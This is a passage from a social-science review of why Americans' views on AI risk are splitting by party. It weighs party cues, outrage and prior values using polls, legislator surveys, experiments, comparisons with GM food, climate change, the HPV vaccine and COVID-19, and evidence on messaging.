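All four explanations could be partly true. A president might dismiss warnings about AI because his voters already want to beat China, and his remarks might then infuriate the other party. Evidence for one therefore doesn't refute the others, and the most useful findings are those that only one explanation predicts.

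### OpenAI, Anthropic and the president

Changes in the reputations of AI companies fit the idea that people follow party cues. In 2024, according to Axios, Republicans scored OpenAI's reputation 1 point higher than Democrats did in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of America's most visible brands. By 2026, after Trump had returned to office and embraced the industry, the difference had grown to 12 points. Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also became relatively more popular with Republicans.

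Anthropic is a useful comparison because it fell out with the administration. Early in 2026 the company refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic's scores from the two parties were only 1 point apart, and it ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

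If Republicans simply copied Trump, they should have rated Anthropic much lower than Democrats did. Perhaps his attack canceled out the extra warmth that Republicans feel toward other AI companies. Few people may have followed the dispute, or both parties may have liked a company known for caution. Earlier scores would help decide between these explanations, but the poll first included Anthropic in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026).

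The widening party gap in views of OpenAI doesn't have to come from politicians either. The Washington Times links some of the public's cooler feelings about the company to its shift from a nonprofit toward profit. That shift might bother Democrats more than Republicans without any signal from a party leader. Opinions of OpenAI are also only loosely related to concern about AI risk, since someone can admire the company's products and still fear what its next model might do.

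### A change of president

After the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, Democrats became the party with less trust in the government's ability to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with answers from February 2026. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%.

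Outrage about AI would not easily explain this reversal. Angry posts could have made Democrats more worried, but they would not obviously have made Republicans more confident in federal regulators. A change of president explains both changes, and pollsters can test this explanation by checking whether the gap reverses again if a Democrat wins in 2028.

Pew also asked whether American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, a question that wasn't directly about the president. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence that they would. In 2026 the figures were 53% and 65%. This shift fits all three explanations: people may have come to see the companies as Trump's allies, so the change of president could have affected their answers indirectly; Republicans might have taken their cue from his praise of the industry; and Democrats might have grown angrier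 at its executives.

### Jobs and China

For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who they thought would win and lose from AI. The questions covered prices, product quality and whether AI would help workers or replace them (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). The researchers then used latent class analysis, which groups people by the pattern of their answers instead of by traits such as age or income.

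The study found four groups of people with different beliefs about AI. One group expected AI to help workers and make products cheaper and better. A significant part of the public expected AI to harm consumers and replace workers' skills. These pessimists preferred policies that delay job losses, while optimists preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. The beliefs also divided voters along existing party lines.

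This makes it plausible that people base their view of AI on what they already think about employers and markets. But a survey taken at one time can't show which came first. A Democrat might expect job losses because she distrusts big companies, or because the politicians she likes keep warning about them.

Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit the divisions, which suggests that prior beliefs and party cues may work together. But voters don't seem to copy every politician's reasoning. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and found systematic differences in how the two groups thought AI would affect firms, consumers and workers. This is only weak evidence against party cues in the United States, where a voter is more likely to follow the president than a town councilor.

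Personal interests seem to explain less of the gap. In the Axios Harris poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and wages. Age seems to explain little of this 8-point difference, although Axios suggests it is part of the reason because young people lean Democratic and worry about entry-level jobs. Among Generation Z, 42% expected harm, compared with 33% to 39% of older generations. Even if Generation Z's share of Democrats were 10 percentage points larger than its share of Republicans, age would account for less than 1 point of the difference.

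Competition with China is a more plausible cause of the party gap. According to Goddard, the Politico Poll in September 2026 found that many Americans saw serious risks from AI but wanted to stay ahead of other countries, and that Trump's voters felt this especially strongly. Respondents were split on whether to slow down to reduce the risk if that might mean falling behind.

A Republican and a Democrat who agree about how dangerous AI is could therefore still disagree about slowing it down, even without outrage, because they disagree about how dangerous China is. Fear of China is harder to separate from party cues than from outrage, because Trump gives competition with China as his reason for opposing a slowdown. Some of his voters will have worried about China for decades, and others may be repeating his argument.

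### How state legislators divided

The best evidence for older disagreements comes from before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. They also studied the debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

Most legislators in both parties considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans), and 65% of all the legislators wanted to start regulating right away. The parties disagreed about how to regulate AI, though. Formal government regulation had the support of 67% of Democrats but 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred less formal oversight.

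The parties also agreed about some uses of AI but not others. The table shows the share of each party who thought the risks of each use outweighed its benefits.

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% | D +5 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 28% | 31% | R +3 |
| Replacing human labor | 30% | 18% | D +12 |
| Police use | 51% | 18% | D +33 |
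| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | D +36 |

Only about 43 of the legislators were Democrats, so these gaps have a margin of error of up to 18 points. The gaps on police and weapons are too large to be chance, but the one on labor isn't. Just 2% of the legislators the researchers contacted took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

Policing and defense divided the parties long before AI did, while self-driving cars were not clearly associated with either party. This is what the explanation based on prior values predicts. Neither Trump's 2026 remarks nor the recent anger about AI can explain the survey's results, because the survey predates both.

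The case studies show how a bill's details can bring such disagreements into the open. Jacobson and colleagues identify four "partisan triggers": how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the bill falls under.

| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to information about software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous |
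| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent before AI reviews a job applicant's video interview | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race from some employers that use AI in hiring | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers test their systems for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition for police and public schools | Democrats and some Republicans |

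In Idaho, the bill's supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents denied this or called it speculative, and the bill narrowly passed its committee. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then shifted his argument to transparency and dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. The amended bill passed without opposition.

Industry also mattered, and it sometimes favored regulation. A trade group for bail insurers helped draft the Idaho bill, because courts that rely on risk assessments may release more defendants without bail. In Colorado's insurance debate, insurers and chambers of commerce opposed civil rights and consumer groups. No academics testified, and the parties split. A year later, six academics supported the restrictions on facial recognition, the software's users were divided, and some Republicans who had opposed the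 insurance bill voted for the restrictions.

Outrage could still explain the split, since the parties divided when debates included a charge of racism, which can be seen as an outraged message. Jacobson and colleagues did not measure anger, so they can't rule this out. But Chaney also used strong moral language, warning of "constitutional violations being shrouded in technology", and his bill won every vote. In these cases, whether the complaint belonged to one party seems to have mattered more than whether it was moral.

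The researchers studied only bills that became law, which leaves out any that died because the parties could not agree. They also caution that early agreement may have been shallow. A Republican could support a notice requirement to prevent stricter rules, while a Democrat supported it as a step toward them. In that case, a party gap would appear once legislators proposed something stronger, even if nobody had become angrier.

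### Did the gap open in September 2026?

September 2026 looks like a natural test of party cues. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of the companies developing the most advanced AI called for a slowdown so regulation could catch up, and that Trump pushed back because he thought it would give China an advantage. He had taken this position by September 14, according to Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026). If Republicans follow his lead, they should have become less worried about AI soon afterward, or at least less worried relative to Democrats.

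To test this, a pollster would have to ask supporters of each party the same question shortly before and after. No published polls seem to do this. Labow reports a poll on the pace of AI, and YouGov asked how serious AI's risks are. Both polls date from late September, and neither question has an earlier party breakdown for comparison.

The Politico Poll covered AI in both May and September, but its published results concern different questions. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports that in May, only 13% of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. About three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to follow. A voter could want such rules in May and oppose a slowdown in September without changing their mind.

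Older polls suggest that at least some of the gap existed before September. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues asked Americans whether the government should strictly regulate AI (*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed, a gap of 12 points. When Navigator Research asked about wanting more regulation in October 2026, the gap was 13 points. The pollsters and wording differ, so the two results don't establish a trend, but they give no sign that the events of September divided the parties over regulation.

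Eichen and colleagues describe the parties as "of one mind", partly because party had no significant effect once they adjusted for characteristics such as race, income, age and ideology. Adjusting for ideology removes much of what separates the parties, so the result suggests that party membership added little to what people's general political outlook already predicted. That is more consistent with people relying on their prior values than with people following party cues.

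YouGov's September figures may reflect Trump's influence. Among independents, 45% called the risks of AI very serious, much closer to Democrats (53%) than to Republicans (29%). If Democratic politicians had caused the gap by raising concern among their own supporters, independents should have been closer to Republicans. The figures fit better with something keeping Republican concern low, which could have been Trump's dismissals of the risks, but also a long-standing dislike of regulation or fear of China.

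*Trump and AI* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on September 15 and 16, just after Trump's intervention. The results suggest that many Republicans had not followed him.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's performance as president | 4% | 77% | 32% |
| Approve of his handling of AI | 4% | 40% | 15% |
| Not sure about his handling of AI | 10% | 42% | 36% |
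| Prioritize safety over innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Think Trump prioritizes innovation | 63% | 42% | 60% |
| Think Trump prioritizes safety | 3% | 28% | 9% |

The parties were 7 points apart on safety, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a poll of this size. But they were 36 points apart on Trump's handling of AI, another sign that naming a politician widens the gap.

Many Republicans also seem not to know Trump's position, which would keep them from following it. Only 42% thought he put innovation first, while 28% thought he put safety first, as most Republicans themselves did. If Trump keeps repeating his view and more Republicans learn it, their own support for safety may fall, or they may start to disapprove of his AI policy. Pollsters could find out which by asking Republicans again about their own priority, Trump's priority, and their approval of his AI policy.

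Even a perfect pair of polls would leave some doubt. Trump spoke while the news was full of AI hacks and frightening predictions, so a wider gap could reflect his remarks, the parties' different reactions to the hacks, or anger about either. He had also signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, so attentive Republicans may have adopted his views long before he spoke in September.

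### Splits inside the parties

Republicans disagree with one another about AI more than we would expect if party leaders controlled opinion on it. In the summer of 2025, Trump's spending and tax bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. States that regulated anyway would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding. Eichen and colleagues report that 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

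The senators probably agreed less than the vote suggests, because those who liked the moratorium had little to gain from defending it once it was sure to lose. Republican leaders in Congress later tried again to block state AI laws and failed, and Trump then issued his executive order.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, tested how voters responded to such attempts. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, with large samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. In an experiment, they told each person about a Democratic or Republican candidate who held one of three positions on AI, chosen at random, and asked whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

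One of the positions was support for limiting state AI regulation, often called federal preemption. Republican-leaning voters had heard Trump make the same case for it, but those in the 17 states where he did best in 2024 turned against Republican candidates who supported it, while those in the states where he did worst preferred such candidates.

Toscano and Stone attribute the difference to local politics, possibly because different parties govern the two states. Preemption would take authority from a Republican state government in Utah and a Democratic one in California, so Republicans in both states may be judging it by which level of government their party controls. The researchers did not test this, and Republicans in the two states may differ in other ways.

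The experiment also warrants caution, because people are bad at predicting how a single issue will affect their vote, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge, and because their institute has campaigned against preemption. However, the candidates' positions were assigned at random, so differences in who saw which candidate can't easily explain the contrast between states.

The same survey shows that Republicans can also appeal to anger about AI. Toscano and Stone showed voters statements by public figures without naming the speakers. Forty-four percent agreed with Republican Senator Josh Hawley that AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" and is installing a rich and powerful elite. Only 32% agreed with the technology investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation.

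Hawley's statement is close to a textbook example of outrage, with a victim and someone to blame. If Republicans hear it from Hawley and Democrats hear something similar from Bernie Sanders, outrage could make both parties more hostile to AI companies without dividing them. A calmer moral statement by Pope Leo XIV asked AI developers to "cultivate moral discernment". It drew 60% agreement, more than Hawley's, but the two statements differ in much more than tone.

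### What happens when a politician talks about AI?

In the largest experiment on turning AI into a political issue, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some participants read a statement by a fictional politician about automation, AI and the economy, while a control group read nothing.

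The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two. Participants then answered policy questions and could sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

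| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Participants' views on policy moved in the direction of the statement they had read, but the optimistic and balanced statements made them less willing to act. Among people who chose a petition, these two statements also increased the share choosing the balanced petition, by 3.9 and 6.1 points respectively. Battiston and colleagues call this shift a reduction in polarization. They suggest it helps explain why politicians had made so little use of the issue, since a party seeking conflict gains little from a subject that moves people toward the middle.

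Opinions moved toward the middle partly because the statements mostly affected people who had disagreed with them. The optimistic statement reduced support for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about jobs mainly among optimists. The researchers found no significant differences by political ideology or country. However, the statements increased polarization among people over 65 and those whose work was highly exposed to AI.

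The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad for these results. The pessimistic statement, the closest of the three to a warning, did not significantly reduce people's willingness to sign. It did not make them more likely to choose the balanced petition either. Only about 3% of the sample went beyond expressing an intention and signed on the website.

"Polarization" here also means a choice between optimistic and pessimistic petitions, not a party gap. The fictitious politician had no party, so participants received an argument without a party cue. The statements were about jobs rather than catastrophe and described no outrageous behavior. The experiment is therefore good evidence that arguments about AI and work don't automatically divide left from right, but it didn't test the effect of a speaker like Donald Trump or a furious message.

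About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences in their policy views. Whichever explanation is right, a single statement is probably too weak to create a lasting party gap, so the most important experiments will have to repeat the message for weeks.

### The missing test

No study has followed individuals to test whether those who see more outraged content about AI later change their views, and whether Democrats and Republicans change differently. Researchers already have most of the tools. They could record or rearrange the AI posts in people's feeds with a browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues built, then survey the same people for several months. They would also have to record which political leaders appeared in the posts, because angry posts about AI often contain party cues.

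An experiment could test the effects of outrage and party leaders separately. Participants would read either a neutral or an outraged account of the same failure by an AI company, and half of each group would also be told where their party's leaders stood. If outrage divides the parties, the outraged account should widen the gap even among readers who weren't told the leaders' positions. If leaders divide them, learning those positions should widen the gap even among readers of the neutral account.

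Such an experiment would have to be large. When about half of each party gives a certain answer, the margin of error on the difference between two party gaps is roughly 1.96/√n, where n is the number of people from each party who see each version. A margin of 5 points requires an n of about 1,540. With two parties and four versions, the total is about 12,300 people, slightly more than Battiston and colleagues surveyed in three countries.

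A smaller trial is testing whether people's sense of identity affects their response to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, Wang (2026) registered a plan to recruit 600 to 800 participants online by November 1, 2026. Participants first say what they expect from AI. Some then reflect on an economic group they belong to, some on a cultural group, and the rest on neither. Everyone then gives their views on policies about inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, and divides $100 among four organizations working on different economic and social problems.

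If thinking about a cultural group changes where people send the money, that would suggest the same expectations about AI can lead to different politics, depending on which identity comes to mind. Politicians and angry posts could both bring an identity to mind, so the trial can't show which of them causes the party gap. The recruitment period also includes September, so participants who joined early and late may have heard very different news about AI.

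Wang had posted no results when the registration was last updated on September 6. With 600 participants, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 standard deviations in how two identity groups respond. Milli and colleagues found a smaller difference in anger, 0.47 standard deviations, between Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds, so the trial could easily miss an effect of ordinary size.

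## Why did some other risks become partisan and others not?

Moral opposition to a technology can be widespread without dividing the parties. In a 2013 survey, nearly half of Americans wanted to prohibit genetic modification of plants and animals whatever the benefits, yet Democrats and Republicans held almost identical views on whether genetically modified (GM) food was safe. Climate change, the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) and COVID-19 did divide Americans, and in each case people could see political leaders or groups taking opposite sides. This pattern is consistent with party cues mattering more than outrage, although four cases can't prove it.

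### GM food: moral opposition without a party gap

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, found that 64% of a sample of Americans, matched to the population by age, gender and income, opposed genetically engineering plants and animals. Of these opponents, 71% wanted to prohibit it no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks.

By this measure, GM food was more moralized than AI is now. When Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked Americans similar questions about AI, roughly 22% opposed its least popular use regardless of the consequences, compared with 46% for GM food.

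People moralize GM food without dividing by party, which suggests that moralization alone isn't enough to make a risk partisan. Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights* (2016) found that 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought GM food was worse for people's health than other food. In a 2014 survey, Pew had also found no significant difference between the parties on whether it was safe to eat. Scott and colleagues suspect that liberals object because they feel connected to nature and conservatives because they feel responsible for God's creation.

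However, opponents of GM food seemed more disgusted than angry. On a nine-point scale, absolute opponents rated their disgust at someone eating GM food at 5.5, compared with 4.4 for other opponents. Anger did not distinguish the two groups once the researchers accounted for disgust. GM food is therefore stronger evidence that moralization is not enough to make a risk partisan than that outrage is not enough. Comparing Democrats' and Republicans' views of fishing that kills dolphins would be a better test of outrage, because 72% of participants opposed it absolutely and anger set those participants apart.

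Critics also doubt that opposition to GM food is absolute. *No Absolutism Here* (2016), a reply in the same journal, argues that perceived harm explains 30 times as much of the variance in absolute opponents' moral judgments as disgust does. But in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, a survey of France, Germany and the United States by Inbar, Scott and Rozin, most opponents again said they ignored consequences. Even if the critics are right about why people object, they don't explain why opposition doesn't differ by party.

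A more serious problem is that few people cared much about GM food. Only 16% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that they cared a great deal about it, so politicians had little to gain by taking it up. The surveys also did not track what party leaders said. They show that moral opposition can exist without sorting by party, but not that a lack of party cues prevented such sorting.

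We can learn more about cues from recent changes in the politics of food. "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) is a movement led by Trump's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. According to farmdoc daily, a University of Illinois publication, the share of Democrats with a positive view of MAHA fell from 66% in May 2025 to 50% in August, while the Republican share went from 94% to 91%. The party gap grew from 28 points to 41.

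That question names a movement tied to the Trump administration, so some Democrats may have been judging the administration rather than the food. When KFF (2026), a health policy organization, asked voters which party they trusted on food additives and pesticides, 31% chose Democrats, 27% chose Republicans and 31% chose neither. Democrats can evidently oppose a Republican campaign about food before voters clearly trust either party more on the issue.

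### Climate change: a gap that took decades

In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans attributed global warming mainly to pollution from human activities. By March 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The party gap had grown from 20 points to 62. Pew, which offers respondents different answer choices, found a 54-point gap in the same month. Pew's gap has been at least 46 points in every survey since 2016 (Branch, 2026, *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change*).

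Party leaders have sent clear signals about climate change. Gallup contrasts the strong measures that Barack Obama and Joe Biden took against it with the Trump administration's doubts that it is real. But Republican skepticism had been growing since the 1990s, long before Trump was president.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Democrats' warnings appeared in the news first and that Republican doubt was a reaction against Democratic leaders. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 and used software to measure the political messages in news coverage over the same period. Changes in skepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats.

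An essay published by the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group, similarly argues that Republicans mostly heard about the dangers of climate change from politicians they already opposed. It says that leaders can repel their opponents' supporters as well as attract their own.

The association in the polls could have another cause. For example, a proposal for an expensive climate law might both prompt Democrats to give speeches and make Republicans doubt the science. Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans, which gives better evidence of causation. But a survey experiment can't reproduce decades of news, so the size of the effect outside the experiment is uncertain.

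Jan Magnus and his coauthors put more weight on the people around us. Their working paper on American climate opinion concludes that social pressure matters much more than the media. The two accounts are compatible if leaders first attach a view to a party and friends and neighbors then enforce it. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) gives a reason people would rely on leaders: few voters can judge climate science for themselves, so they use their party's position as a shortcut. It adds that these shortcuts are often unreliable.

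Outrage may have helped spread these signals. Among the climate tweets from 2015 that Brady and colleagues studied, those with more negative moral-emotional words tended to get more retweets. But the parties were already far apart by then, so the tweets can't show what started the divide.

### Two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses

HPV and hepatitis B are both viruses that can spread through sex and cause cancer. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, ask why only the HPV vaccine caused a political fight. States across the country required the hepatitis B vaccine for school enrollment without controversy, and more than 90% of 13- and 14-year-olds had received it by the time of the HPV dispute. After regulators approved Merck's HPV vaccine in 2006, dozens of states considered requiring it too, and all but one rejected the idea over the next few years.

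One explanation is that people objected on moral grounds to vaccinating young girls against a sexually transmitted disease. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that includes Kahan, calls this "not wrong" but "incomplete", because people could have made the same objection to the hepatitis B vaccine.

Kahan and Landrum trace the difference to Merck's decisions about its HPV vaccine. The company asked for fast-track approval, which initially limited the vaccine to girls because the case for faster approval rested on preventing cervical cancer. Journalists then wrote stories with headlines such as "Cancer Sluts" and "The Slut Shot". Merck also campaigned for state legislatures to make the vaccine compulsory, although public health boards normally make such decisions with little publicity. It paid for lobbying by Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and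 opposing abortion restrictions.

Merck also tried to win over religious conservatives by contributing to the campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas. Perry ordered schools to require the vaccine, but the legislature overturned his order after journalists discovered the contributions. As a result, many parents first heard of the vaccine through a political dispute rather than from their child's doctor.

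Kahan's experiments support the idea that it matters who seems to be on each side. Participants read arguments for and against the vaccine from invented experts, whose photographs and publications suggested different cultural values. *Fixing the Communications Failures* (Kahan, 2010) reports that participants moved further apart when each expert took the expected side, but that the polarization disappeared when the experts swapped arguments. Kahan's *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* adds that news reports describing a conflict between groups also increased polarization.

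The swap is good evidence that cues influence people, because participants reacted differently depending on who made each argument. The real history is harder to interpret. Sexual headlines, a girls-only vaccine and a lobbying campaign all came at the same time, so outrage and political conflict could each have contributed. Hepatitis B spreads through shared needles and from mother to baby as well as through sex, which makes it easier to discuss without mentioning sex.

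Kahan's research also groups people by cultural values rather than party, so it does not measure a party gap that could be compared with the one on climate change. Perry's order shows that the politicians did not divide neatly by party either.

The HPV dispute did not turn Republicans as a whole against childhood vaccination. In a poll by Harvard (2026) and the de Beaumont Foundation, 77% of the public, including majorities in both parties, said schools should require vaccines. The parties differ more in reputation. In a KFF poll, 41% of voters trusted Democrats more on vaccine policy, while 25% trusted Republicans more.

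### COVID-19: a gap within weeks

Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans on March 20–23, 2020, about a week after Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 (*Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages*, 2021). Democrats were 17 percentage points more likely than Republicans to avoid contact with other people and 12 points more likely to avoid gatherings. They were also more worried and believed that more people had died. The gaps in behavior remained after the researchers adjusted for age, income, education, state and how urban each person's county was.

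Trump's administration had been comparing COVID-19 to seasonal flu since January, and he and conservative media had openly disagreed with public health experts. Democrats in Congress emphasized the threat to health and to workers, while Republicans talked more about China and reopening businesses. *The Partisan Impact on Local Government Dissemination of COVID-19 Information* describes Trump's messages as consistently playing down the danger, and summarizes research in which a model could identify a member's party from a single tweet about COVID-19 76% of the time.

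The timing fits party cues, but a single survey can't show that the gap opened after leaders spoke, and Gadarian and colleagues don't claim that party membership caused it. Democrats and Republicans may have differed from the start in how much they trusted scientists. They might also have reacted to who was president, as Republicans were more worried than Democrats about Ebola during Obama's presidency. *A tale of two pandemics* followed Americans' behavior and beliefs over time and found that the gaps over COVID-19 lasted.

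Canada is the nearest thing to a comparison group. In *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (2020), Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues read 1,260 tweets about COVID-19 by members of Canada's parliament and found no member of any party calling the danger exaggerated. In a survey of 2,499 Canadians in early April 2020, supporters of the three main national parties did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the virus was or in their social distancing.

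These results are adjusted for ideology, and right-wing Canadians did consider the virus somewhat less serious than left-wing ones. Canadian politicians may also have agreed because their voters already did. Still, the results are what we would expect if people needed a signal from their leaders before dividing by party.

Some evidence suggests that American leaders' messages spread further when they were emotional. Box-Steffensmeier and Moses (2021), in *Meaningful messaging*, analyzed 12,031 Facebook posts about COVID-19 by members of Congress and found that the more negative posts were shared more often. But the study measured negative tone, not anger specifically, so a sad post about deaths could count as much as a furious one about the president. Research summarized in *Public Health Messaging on Twitter During the COVID-19 Pandemic* did find more anger and disgust in exchanges between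 Democrats and Republicans than within either party.

### Comparing the four

| Risk | Party gap | Evidence of moralization | What leaders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM food | 1 point in 2016 on whether it is worse for health | 46% absolutely opposed, with disgust more distinctive than anger | Not measured |
| Climate change | 20 points in 2001 and 62 in 2026 on whether humans are the main cause | Moral-emotional tweets shared more | Democrats warned; Trump's administration expressed doubt |
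| HPV vaccine | No party figures; division by cultural values after 2006 | Headlines and objections about sex | Fought over school requirements |
| COVID-19 | 17 points in March 2020 on avoiding contact | Angry exchanges between the parties | Trump played down the danger; Democrats stressed it |

GM food shows that moralization doesn't always lead to partisan sorting. It can't show that outrage has no effect, particularly once the parties have taken sides. In the other cases, cues and moral language appeared together, which makes their effects hard to separate. An angry speech by a party leader, for example, contains both. The best evidence that cues have a separate effect comes from Kahan's experiment with swapped experts and from Canada, where the messengers or their messages differed but the risk was the same.

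Four famous cases are also a poor sample of risks. People remember climate change because it became divisive, and rarely think about the many risks, such as artificial sweeteners, that never divided the parties. The party gaps in the table come from different questions, about causes, health and behavior, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

Most of this history also comes from an older media environment. The HPV dispute began in 2006, and Merkley and Stecula's data end in 2014 and cover news stories rather than social media feeds. Outrage might matter more now that ranked feeds can spread it in hours. We also can't observe what would have happened if Democratic leaders had stayed quiet about climate change, or if Trump had taken COVID-19 seriously from January 2020.

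### What AI shares with each

Like GM food, AI attracts moral opposition from both parties, partly because people find it unnatural. Headlines about AI and GM food are also about equally moralized. But AI is becoming a much more important political issue than GM food was, and national leaders are openly taking sides on it.

As with climate change, experts are warning about a danger from AI that most people can't assess for themselves, and the response could include regulating a powerful industry. The party gaps of 22 to 24 points in the September 2026 polls on AI's pace and seriousness are close to the 20-point gap on the cause of global warming in 2001. A gap of that size can grow much larger, though AI won't necessarily follow the same path. If Merkley and Stecula are right about backlash, Democrats who campaign on AI risk could make Republicans less worried about it.

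The two issues also overlap. UPI (2026) reports a March Gallup poll in which 46% of Americans worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centers, compared with 44% for climate change. A majority of Democrats were this worried about data centers, but no more than 38% of Republicans were.

AI risk resembles the HPV vaccine in how the public learns about it. AI companies, like Merck, have a financial interest in the rules they lobby for, and much of the debate happens in legislatures and election campaigns. Most people have no equivalent of a family doctor to ask about AI, so they may depend even more on politicians and the media.

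In both the COVID-19 pandemic and the debate over AI, a president has dismissed the danger and a party has emphasized China and business. But the pandemic required people to change their daily lives in ways their neighbors could see, such as staying away from gatherings. Worrying about AI requires no visible change, so people have fewer chances to show which side they are on.

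## What does the evidence imply for communicating about AI governance?

Angry posts about a cause spread further than calm ones, but they don't seem to win it more signatures. For people who want rules on AI, the best-supported advice is to find messengers from both parties. Most other advice has weaker evidence behind it, and nobody has tested which messages about AI change votes or laws.

### Shares and signatures

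*Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media* (Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,286,442 posts on X that linked to petitions on Change.org, where anyone can start a petition. The researchers used software to score the posts for outrage and three other kinds of language. Agentic language urges people to act ("we act"), group language stresses a shared identity ("us"), and prosocial language expresses care for others ("generous"). The table shows how each kind of language related to the success of the 24,785 petitions. Each figure is the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that kind of language.

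| Language in the posts | Likes | Reposts | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral outrage | +7% | +10% | No difference |
| Agentic | No clear difference | −3% | +12% |
| Group identity | No clear difference | +3% | +10% |
| Prosocial | No clear difference | No clear difference | +16% |

Outrage could still have helped indirectly, since petitions with more reposts also got more signatures. Leach and colleagues estimated that the extra reposts linked to outrage added about 3% to signatures. But among petitions with the same number of reposts, those expressing more outrage got about 2% fewer signatures, which offset most of the gain.

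That 2% penalty may not mean that anger puts people off. A petition that gets 500 reposts without any outrage probably has another advantage, such as a famous supporter, who could also bring in signatures. The main results held up when the researchers adjusted for the petitions' text. However, the researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and a correlation can't show what would happen if the same campaigner reworded the same post.

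Florida International University describes an earlier study of 45,377 Change.org petitions that supports the same conclusion. The quarter of petitions with the fewest signatures contained many more moral cues. These cues included appeals to duty and religion as well as condemnation, so the study is weaker evidence about anger specifically.

If these patterns hold for AI, a campaigner who writes "we can get this bill through committee" could reach almost as many people as one who only describes the bill. The call to action should also bring in more signatures.

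### The case for anger

Leach doesn't want people to stop expressing outrage. He told Dolan that condemning behavior in the strongest terms is often "both appropriate and necessary".

In "The upside of outrage" (2018), the psychologists Victoria Spring, Daryl Cameron and Mina Cikara argue that moral psychologists have mostly studied the immediate effects of outrage, which are often ugly, and neglected research on how it moves groups to act over time. Singal quotes some of their evidence in *Psychologists claim outrage is getting a bad rap* (2018). Women who read that most men hold hostile sexist beliefs became angrier, and their anger predicted whether they joined a campaign for equal pay. In two experiments about an ongoing conflict, outrage predicted more support for nonviolent peacemaking than hope did. In Penn State's *Does putting the brakes on outrage bottle up social change?*, Spring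 adds that people can use calls for empathy to suppress anger, and that this particularly harms marginalized groups.

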